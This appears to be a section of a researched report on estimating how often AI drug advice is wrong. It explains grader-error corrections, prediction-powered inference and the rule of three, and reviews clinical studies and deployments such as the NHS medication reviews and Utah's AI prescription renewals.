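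A sound rationale is much weaker evidence about the model's advice for the next patient than about its advice for the current one. Pharmacists who approve 100 explanations have confirmed that the explanations are medically correct, but not that the model will change its advice when the facts change. They also cannot conclude that something had no influence on the advice just because no rationale mentions it. In the experiment with drug advertisements, for example, most of the free-text answers did not mention the advertisement.

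A tester could check whether the interaction affects a model's advice by asking for the woman's flecainide dose many times with fluoxetine on her medication list and many times without it. In both versions, her doctor would propose 100 mg every 12 hours and explain that her cardiologist has a reason for exceeding the labelled starting dose. If the model objected to the higher dose equally often in both versions, its explanation about CYP2D6 would probably not be the reason for its advice.

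## Estimating an error rate from imperfect checks

A hospital that wants to know how often a model's advice will be wrong for future patients needs an error rate. Reading the model's rationales cannot provide one. A test score does not provide one directly, because the grader makes mistakes, the test cases may differ from the hospital's patients, and the worst errors may be too rare to appear in the test. Statistics can correct for some of these problems if testers first decide what they are counting.

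### Four error rates from the same answers

Suppose a model advises 40 patients. It makes 100 drug recommendations and supports them with 1,000 claims. Pharmacists check all of them and follow up the patients:

| Error | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 30 | 1,000 claims | 3% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | 12 | 100 recommendations | 12% |
| Patient who received an unsuitable recommendation | 10 | 40 patients | 25% |
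| Patient who came to harm | 1 | 40 patients | 2.5% |

The rate per claim is the easiest to manipulate. If the model added 1,000 true but trivial claims, the rate would fall to 1.5% without helping any patient. A reader also cannot convert it into the other rates, because every claim in an unsuitable recommendation may be true, as when the model gives the labelled flecainide dose for a woman with a recent heart attack.

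The rate per recommendation is more useful for comparing models, and the rate per patient is more useful for planning how many pharmacists must check the advice. Harm matters most, but it depends on people as well as the model. A pharmacist who catches a wrong dose lowers the harm rate without making the model better, so the same model may have a higher harm rate in a hospital with fewer checks.

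### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two figures describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose 700 of a model's 1,000 answers are correct, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It accepts 630 of the correct answers and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so the measured accuracy is 69%. In general:

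measured accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Grouping the terms that contain the true accuracy gives:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true accuracy gives:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.70 = 0.70, which matches the true value. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

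The measured accuracy is only one point too low here because the 70 wrong rejections nearly cancel out the 60 wrong acceptances. The two kinds of error would not balance this way with other models. The same grader would give 41% to a model that is right 30% of the time and 86.5% to one that is right 95% of the time, shrinking a gap of 65 points to 45.5.

Overall agreement with experts is not enough to make the correction, because it does not separate a grader's sensitivity from its specificity. For example, *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tests models that help doctors during consultations, reports that its grader agreed with trained annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 scoring items.

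### A corrected score above 100%

The *FDARxBench* test of questions about drug labels shows what can go wrong with a small validation sample. Xiong and colleagues had three annotators from computer science and biomedical data science judge some of the answers, and compared the automated grader with their consensus. The published figures for 19 factual answers imply that the grader accepted 8 of the 12 correct answers and none of the 7 wrong ones. For 15 multi-step answers, they imply that it accepted 4 of 7 correct answers and rejected 7 of 8 wrong ones. Applying the correction to GPT-5.1's scores gives:

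| Questions | What the model received | Measured accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Whole label | 54.6% | 82% |
| Factual | Right passage only | 81.0% | 121.5% |
| Multi-step | Whole label | 46.1% | 75% |
| Multi-step | Right passage only | 80.5% | 152% |

If the grader accepted two thirds of correct answers and no wrong ones, as it did in the sample, even a perfect model would score at most 67%. But all ten models scored about 78% or more on factual questions when given the right passage, so the sample's figures cannot describe the grader's accuracy in that setting.

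The sample is too small to fix the correction. A result of 8 out of 12 has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 86%, and even 7 out of 7 is compatible with a specificity of only 65%. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. If M is the measured accuracy, A the corrected accuracy, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then:

variance of A = [M(1 − M)/n + (1 − A)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + A² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

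Here n is the number of answers graded automatically, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the validation sample. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval for GPT-5.1's corrected score on factual questions with the whole label is about 51% to 100%. This interval includes the measured score of 54.6%, so the sample does not establish that the measured score is too low. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 12 correct answers in the sample, so grading thousands more questions automatically would barely reduce it.

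The result also depends on how the testers handle disagreements between annotators. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 15 of the 19 factual answers. Among these, the grader accepted 8 of 9 correct answers and rejected all 6 wrong ones. Using only these 15 answers to estimate the grader's error rates would change the corrected scores from 82% and 121.5% to 61% and 91%. The new scores look more plausible, but leaving out disputed answers probably makes the grader's task easier than it was in the full test.

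The correction can also produce impossible results outside medicine. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of product and film recommendations, it pushed three of four film results below zero because specificity was estimated from only three labels. Inaccurate graders make the problem worse. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the correction divides by 0.2, which makes any sampling error in the measured accuracy five times as large.

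### Why a correction may not transfer

A larger sample would still not justify using one correction for every setting. For example, when a model has the whole label, the grader may reject more of its correct answers because they go beyond the answer key. Xiong and colleagues published validation figures for each type of question, but not for each setting or model.

A shared correction can rank two models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example with biology questions from a general examination collection. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades from one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same sensitivity and specificity widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points in the wrong direction.

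The grader could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. A tester comparing two models' drug recommendations should therefore validate the grader on answers from both.

### Severe errors that never appear in the test

Suppose a tester finds no severe error in n independent cases. If the true rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with it is the one that makes this chance 5%:

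(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

r ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. The result is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without complications.

If 300 cases contain no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a hospital that requested 100,000 recommendations a year could expect 1,000 severe errors. A single severe error among the 300 cases would raise the upper limit on the true rate to about 1.6%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no severe errors.

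Drug trials have the same limitation. For long-term treatments of conditions that are not life-threatening, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends giving the drug to 1,500 people before approval, 100 of them for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. If the reaction takes a year to develop, only the 100 people treated that long could show it, so even if none of them does, the rate could be as high as 3%. The FDA therefore expects some risks to emerge only after approval.

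*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 30 of the 300 test patients had kidney failure, the limit for them would be about 10%. The same article warns that the rule is less informative when the usual rate of an event is far below the limit. If doctors make a certain severe error once in 5,000 cases, 300 cases without that error cannot show that a model is as safe as they are.

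How much a clean result shows also depends on how well the grader detects severe errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug studies to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In the experiment by Farrow and colleagues, *HealthBench* scores fell for only about a fifth of the planted dose errors. If a grader catches one severe error in five and flags none in 300 cases, the upper limit on the severe error rate is 3 / (300 × 0.2) = 5%.

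False alarms, by contrast, make the estimated error rate too high. If severe errors occur in 1 in 10,000 cases and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real error. An expert must therefore read the flagged answers before anyone uses them to estimate a rate.

### Which cases the test includes

The mix of patients can change an error rate as much as the choice of model. Suppose a model gives bad advice to 2% of patients with healthy kidneys and 20% of those with kidney failure. A test with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 11%. In a clinic where 5% of patients have kidney failure, the rate would be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. If the testers publish both group rates, any clinic can calculate the rate for its own patients.

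Choosing hard cases has a larger effect. Suppose testers start with 1,000 cases and keep only the 100 that an older model got wrong. A new model gets 40 of these wrong and would have gotten 30 of the other 900 wrong, so its error rate is 40% on the test but 7% on all 1,000 cases. The older model's error rate is 100% on the test but 10% overall, so the test greatly exaggerates the improvement. To estimate the new model's overall rate, the testers could add a random 90 of the 900 discarded cases and count each of them ten times.

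### Repeated questions about the same drug

Ten questions about one drug are less informative than ten questions about different drugs, because a model that knows little about a drug may get most of them wrong. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for this, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of questions per drug and ρ is the correlation between the results for two questions about the same drug. Suppose a test has 300 questions, ten about each of 30 drugs. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the test provides about as much information as 55 unrelated questions. If ρ is 1, it provides only as much as 30 unrelated questions, and finding no severe errors would rule out only error rates above about 10%.

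Real tests can have large design effects. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test provided about as much information as 1,030 unrelated questions. *FDARxBench* has a similar structure, with 17,223 questions about 700 labels.

The medical consultation test with 95.37% agreement gives a margin of error of 0.66 points, calculated as if all 3,864 items were independent. But the items came from 216 sessions, about 18 per session, and a correlation of only 0.1 within sessions would widen the margin to about 1.1 points. All the answers also came from one model.

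One remedy is to resample whole groups, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. For *FDARxBench*, a program would draw 700 labels at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score from all the questions about those labels. Repeating this many times shows how much the score depends on which drugs were in the test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for error bars are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

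Asking a model the same question many times adds no new patients or drugs. In an example by Miller, in which questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, unlimited repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance in the score, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

### Adding a few expert grades to many automated ones

Experts can estimate accuracy without any automated grader by marking a random sample of answers, but a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, narrows it by adding automated grades for many more answers:

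estimated accuracy = share of the large set that the grader accepts + average of (expert grade − automated grade) in the sample

Suppose the automated grader accepts 69% of 10,000 answers. Pharmacists mark another 200, chosen at random, and accept 142 (71%), while the grader accepts 137 of the same 200 (68.5%). The grader is 2.5 points too strict in this sample, so the corrected estimate of the acceptance rate is 71.5%.

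A later version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the automated grades count:

estimated accuracy = expert accuracy in the sample + λ × (automated accuracy in the large set − automated accuracy in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the grader out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed weight, the estimate is right on average even if the grader is biased. A good choice of weight makes the estimate more precise.

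Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas show the size of the gain for the earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% and a true accuracy of 70%. Each method below uses 200 expert grades, and all but the first also use 10,000 automated ones:

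| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±6.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±4.6 points |

With the best weight on the automated grades, 200 expert grades give an estimate about as precise as 380 expert grades would alone. The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse than ignoring the automated grader. Lee and colleagues also found that the correction did worse than ignoring the grader for all seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between models' answers. On an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to help.

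Prediction-powered inference assumes that the expert-graded answers are a random sample of the answers being tested. Suppose the pharmacists instead grade answers from an older, harder set, in which the model is right half the time. The same grader would accept 55% of these, so it would look 5 points too lenient. The estimate for the new answers would then be 64% instead of 70%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 70%, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both sets.

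Both methods treat the experts' verdicts as the truth, so a mistake the experts share stays in the estimate. Prediction-powered inference also needs enough expert grades. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows, for a simplified case, that PPI++ does worse than expert grades alone below a minimum sample size, and at any size if the automated grades are unrelated to the experts'. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a method for planning the sample.

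Testers may want experts to focus on the most doubtful answers. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume that testers choose cases without looking at earlier results, although some recent versions let the choice depend on them.

Large samples are still needed when harm is rare. If experts mark 200 answers and find no severe error that the grader missed, such errors could still occur in up to 1.5% of answers. Adding 10,000 automated grades does not lower that limit, because the grader cannot count the errors it misses.

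### What a study should report

Readers can apply an error rate to their own patients only if they know how the testers produced it. A study should state:

- what counts as an error, and whether the rate is per claim, recommendation, patient or harmful event, with the raw counts
- how the testers chose the cases, which ones they discarded, and the results for important groups such as patients with kidney failure
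- how many different patients and drugs the test covers, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated questions about them
- the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model and setting, with the number of answers behind each figure
- who provided the expert grades, how often they disagreed and how the testers settled disagreements
- whether the rate is raw or corrected, and by what method
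- how many severe errors the testers found, the upper limit on their rate even if they found none, and how reliably the grader detects them

Fiedler gives a similar checklist and adds that testers with a poor grader should weaken their claims instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. For GPT-5.1 on *FDARxBench*, this would mean reporting the measured 54.6% alongside the grader's validation counts, rather than replacing it with 82%.

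## Evidence from tools in use

Most of the error rates so far come from examination questions, invented patients or old records, so they do not directly show what happens when someone acts on a model's advice. AI use among physicians surged in 2026, and many now consult it for clinical decisions, as Vaidya reports in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026). The best evidence comes from trials that compare clinicians with and without a tool. Few such trials exist for drug recommendations, so researchers also rely on reviews of patient records, audits of products, and the results that services publish about themselves.

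### Clinicians with and without a tool

In a trial covering 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues built a GPT-4o "safety net" into the electronic records of 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinicians with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to a summary in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found no cases of harm caused by the AI's advice, but also no significant difference in how patients said they were doing soon afterwards.

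The 13% is a relative reduction. If clinicians without the tool made treatment errors in 10 of every 100 visits, clinicians with it would make them in about 8.7. The figure covers all kinds of treatment, so the reduction for drug recommendations alone could be larger or smaller.

Digital prescribing tools in general have a much longer record than those based on language models. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* describes a review of 74 randomised trials in primary care from 2002 to 2025. The tools made an improvement in medication safety 46% more likely, although the trials measured steps in care, not harm to patients. Most of these trials probably tested older systems with fixed rules, so the result may not apply to language models.

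### Six pharmacists in Singapore

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested whether a model helps pharmacists find prescribing errors. They wrote 40 cases across 16 specialties and put 91 errors into the prescriptions, adapted from errors hospital pharmacists had reported. Six pharmacists each reviewed seven or eight cases with notes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and a different seven or eight without them. The pharmacists had 90 minutes for each set. To get credit for an error, a pharmacist had to name the right drug and problem and propose an acceptable action that posed no significant risk.

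| Reviewer | Errors found | Flags that were right | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | 52% | about 44% |
| Pharmacist with the model | 61% | 57% | 66% |

The 44% follows from the abstract, which reports that help from the model raised the detection of serious errors 1.5-fold. The differences in accuracy between the three arms were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), although the results look encouraging. If the arms were equally accurate, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 38% of the time.

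About two thirds of the model's own flags were wrong, but the pharmacists' flags were right slightly more often when they had the model's notes. So the pharmacists must have rejected many of the model's false alarms.

The pharmacists generally did better with the model, but they caught only 43% of wrong doses with it, compared with 52% alone. Ong and colleagues note that dosing practice varies between regions and hospitals, and that the model was trained on general text. Pharmacists may also check a dose less carefully when the model has not flagged it. The study had so few pharmacists that the drop could be due to chance, but scoring lists and claim checks also often miss dosing errors.

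The model wrote its notes without consulting a dosing guide. Ong and colleagues had tried giving five models the hospital's drug information through retrieval. This helped the other four but lowered Claude's accuracy from 51% to 49%, so they used Claude without it. A newer system that looks up doses might do better.

The cases also contained more than two errors each on average, so pharmacists who kept finding errors had good reason to keep looking. Most prescriptions on an ordinary ward are correct, so the pharmacists may be less attentive there and catch fewer errors than they did in the study, with or without the model.

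### Medication reviews for 277 NHS patients

Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on the records of real patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The study has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians (Seugling, 2026). The model read each patient's coded history, listed any problems with their medication and proposed what to do, without a drug reference to consult. An experienced clinician then marked its answers, which were not used to change any patient's treatment.

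| Clinician's judgement | Model's answer | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a change | Every problem and the action right | 71 |
| Needs a change | Every problem right, action partly or wholly wrong | 50 |
| Needs a change | Some problems wrong or missing | 85 |
| Needs no change | No change proposed | 59 |
| Needs no change | Change proposed | 12 |

The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, and it correctly judged whether a change was needed for 95.7% of patients overall. But its answer was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), and for only 71 of the 206 who needed a change (34%). The 95.7% matters most if a hospital uses the model only to choose which patients a pharmacist should see, but the 34% matters if the hospital lets the model decide what to do.

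None of these figures is a rate for ordinary patients, because Normand and colleagues deliberately chose many complicated cases. A third of their original sample had at least one recognised warning sign of unsafe prescribing, compared with about 4% of the 200,000 patients they drew it from.

They sorted the model's 178 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acted despite missing information | 51 | Withhold methotrexate because it interacts with a painkiller, without asking a specialist whether the patient's illness would relapse |
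| Applied a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Restart every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstood how UK care works | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril tablets as a duplicate, although the patient needed both to reach 3.75 mg |
| Got a fact wrong | 25 | Treat Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, as if it contained clopidogrel |
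| Chose an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stop a contraceptive pill before arranging another method |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, the kind that a drug label or database could correct. Many of the others would pass a fact-check of each claim, because the drugs do interact and the guideline does recommend the treatment. This is good evidence that a model can do well on label questions and still give unsuitable advice.

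The model's instructions probably caused some of the failures. They required a specific action and ruled out referral to a specialist unless the model also stated what should happen, which made it harder to give the cautious answer in the methotrexate case. They also gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good answer for a patient on a beta blocker. In the only failure that the study rated as potentially severe, the model advised stopping verapamil at once and did not recognise that the patient took it to control their heart rate. Better instructions would not have fixed everything, because the model mistook combinations of tablets for errors even though its instructions explained that doctors combine tablets to reach a dose.

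The records were also incomplete, with codes but no free-text notes, so the model could not read why a doctor had chosen a drug or what the patient wanted. This gap, more than poor reasoning, may explain some of the model's failures to consider the patient's situation.

The clinician saw the model's answer before judging each patient, which may have influenced the verdict. Normand and colleagues ran the model ten more times to estimate the effect. They calculated that a new run would agree with the clinician in at most 88% of cases on whether the patient needed a change, compared with 96% for the run the clinician saw. The perfect detection rate is therefore doubtful, because a reviewer who starts from the model's list may miss the same problems the model missed.

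### Wrong answers from OpenEvidence, Copilot and Gemini

The company behind OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, claims that almost two thirds of US physicians use it. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined its advice about medicines in a paper for the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. The tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply.

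The miscarriage answer shows that a summary can match its source, and so pass a test of citation support, even when the source is about a different clinical problem. A pharmacist who knows the field would notice, but a doctor in a hurry might see that the study is real and read no further.

Two errors show that the tool can fail in these ways, but estimating how often it does would require a representative sample of clinicians' questions, with correct answers counted as carefully as wrong ones. The errors also do not show that OpenEvidence is worse than its competitors. In the comparison of six free tools on antibiotic doses in kidney failure, it was the most consistent and agreed most closely with the investigators.

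*A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries* (Yorkston, Borrie and Chin, 2026) tested Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini on 20 questions that a medicines information service in New Zealand had answered in November 2023. Both chatbots answered the questions in January 2024 and again in May, and reviewers compared their replies with the service's answers. In the first round, only four of Copilot's replies and two of Gemini's were complete, safe and sufficient to start managing the patient. Most of the others were incomplete, but none carried a high risk of harm. The second round's results were not significantly different.

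These results don't provide a general error rate either. Four out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, and no high-risk replies out of 20 is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. People also tend to send a specialist service the questions they couldn't answer themselves, so these questions were probably harder than those in everyday use. The study appeared in August 2026, more than two years after the tests, and both companies have since replaced the models. Its most lasting finding is that, as in the NOHARM study, the answers more often left something out than recommended something dangerous.

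### Doximity's test of its own dosing tool

In October 2026, Doximity, a US company that runs a network for doctors, released a comparison of drug doses from its dose verification tool, DoseCheck, and from general-purpose AI models. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that DoseCheck outperformed the general-purpose models, which Doximity described as full of errors. The company had a commercial reason to publish the comparison. It has sold its AI products to more than 190 health systems and promotes DoseCheck as evidence of its reliability, according to *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026).

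A vendor's test can still be sound, but its value depends on who chose the questions, who decided the correct doses and whether the other models could look anything up. Doximity says its question-answering tool, Doximity Ask, retrieves doses through validated tools instead of relying on the model's memory. If the general-purpose models had to answer from memory, the comparison would mostly show the benefit of a lookup, as happened when TxAgent was compared with GPT-4o on questions about drug labels. The test would also favour Doximity's tool if the correct doses came from the reference that DoseCheck uses.

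The result is plausible, but it would be much more convincing if outside pharmacists repeated the test with their own questions and answers.

Doximity Ask has also been tested on NOHARM. Fortune (2026) reported in July that it ranked first, but the head of OpenEvidence disputed the score and objected to letting companies ask for re-tests. Most of the harmful errors in that test were again omissions, which a dose checker would not find.

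### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Patients confirm their identity on a website and answer a chatbot's questions about their health. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then sends the renewal to a local pharmacy or transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

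The programme covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and the company left out all injected drugs. Renewal is a narrower task than those in most of the tests, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose. The system must check whether anything has changed that makes them unsuitable.

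State officials set out three phases in Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026):

1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The system issues renewals, and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards.
3. A doctor reviews a random sample.

Seven months after the launch, the programme was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months as percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

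| System's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renew | 66 |
| Renew | Get more information first | 6 |
| Send to a doctor | Right to do so | 19 |
| Send to a doctor | Too cautious | 9 |

The doctors thus agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. A second doctor reviewed the ones that the first had questioned, and at least one of the two approved 97% of all the recommended renewals. The 97% is a lenient measure because a second opinion on only the questioned renewals can only raise the agreement, and nobody reports a second opinion on the renewals that the first doctor accepted. The second doctor approved about two thirds of the questioned renewals (6 of every 9), so the doctors often disagreed with each other about how much information a renewal needs.

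All the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. They judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the system had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have had no way of knowing. Suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation had taken flecainide safely for a year and then had a heart attack. The pharmacy database would show a valid prescription, and the renewal would look routine unless the system asked a question that revealed the heart attack. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers this problem and examines whether the programme should require access to patients' health records.

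After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When the system and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The lack of reports is only partly reassuring, because a doctor approved every renewal and some harms take longer than three months to appear.

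Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. Under the plan, doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, according to a January report by Fortune (2026). If they found no serious errors in those 250, then by the rule of three, the rate in that category could still be up to 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. In a later phase in which doctors checked 10% of renewals, lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 reviews without a serious error, and therefore about 30,000 renewals.

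*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the threshold as the first 250 patients. If that means 250 in total, doctors would see fewer than two patients per drug on average and could easily miss a fault that affected only one drug.

Doctronic also told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The figure is little help in judging the renewals, because the company reviewed those cases itself and treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a drug.

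Results can also go out of date when a company changes its system. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust its system to approve more renewals, since doctors had found 31% of the system's referrals too cautious. Some of the extra approvals might be wrong, and the 91% figure would no longer apply. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that a vendor may make large changes after a system is adopted, with less scrutiny than the system received at the start.

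In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the programme. They argued that renewing a prescription requires reassessing side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. By October, it had widened the experiment to other companies, and two large health systems had joined, as Bruce reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

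### Lawsuits and case reports

The lawsuits filed in 2026 over ChatGPT's medication advice contain allegations, not findings. A complaint gives one side's account and quotes the parts of a conversation that side chose. Even a full transcript would show only what the chatbot wrote. To establish that the advice caused an injury, a court would also need to know what the person took, what else they had read or been told, and what would have happened without the advice.

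Case reports by doctors are usually more careful about the medical facts, and they can reveal failures that no test writer foresaw. The NHS study provides a small example. Few people would think to test a model on what Monomil XL contains, but a clinician who read the model's answers found three different mistakes about it. Once someone reports such a failure, testers can write questions about it and measure how common it is.

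Reports alone cannot establish the error rate. Ten reports of a wrong dose could come from 10,000 conversations or from 10 million, and the error rate would differ a thousandfold. The number of reports is also an unreliable count of the errors. A patient who feels ill may never connect the illness with a chatbot's advice, a doctor may not ask, and a pharmacist who corrects a bad dose has no injury to report. Publicity can cause a burst of reports when the error rate has not changed.

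### Whether clinicians catch errors by reviewing the reasons

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software must advise health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on it. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it does not intend to enforce the device rules when otherwise exempt software offers a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption does not cover advice to patients, but the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

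The exemption assumes that a professional who can see the reasons will notice bad advice. Evidence for this is mixed. The Singapore pharmacists rejected many of the model's false alarms but caught fewer wrong doses with its help, and the NHS clinician seems to have moved towards the answers on the screen. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a growing body of research in which physicians often missed errors in AI-generated medical information. Seugling summarises a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out.

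Some faults, such as an omission or the influence of an advertisement, may not show in the model's reasons. Neither the Singapore study nor the NHS study compared clinicians who saw the reasons with clinicians who saw only the recommendation, so neither isolated the effect of the reasons. Researchers could measure that effect by planting wrong doses in a model's advice, showing the reasons to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, and counting how many in each group change the dose.
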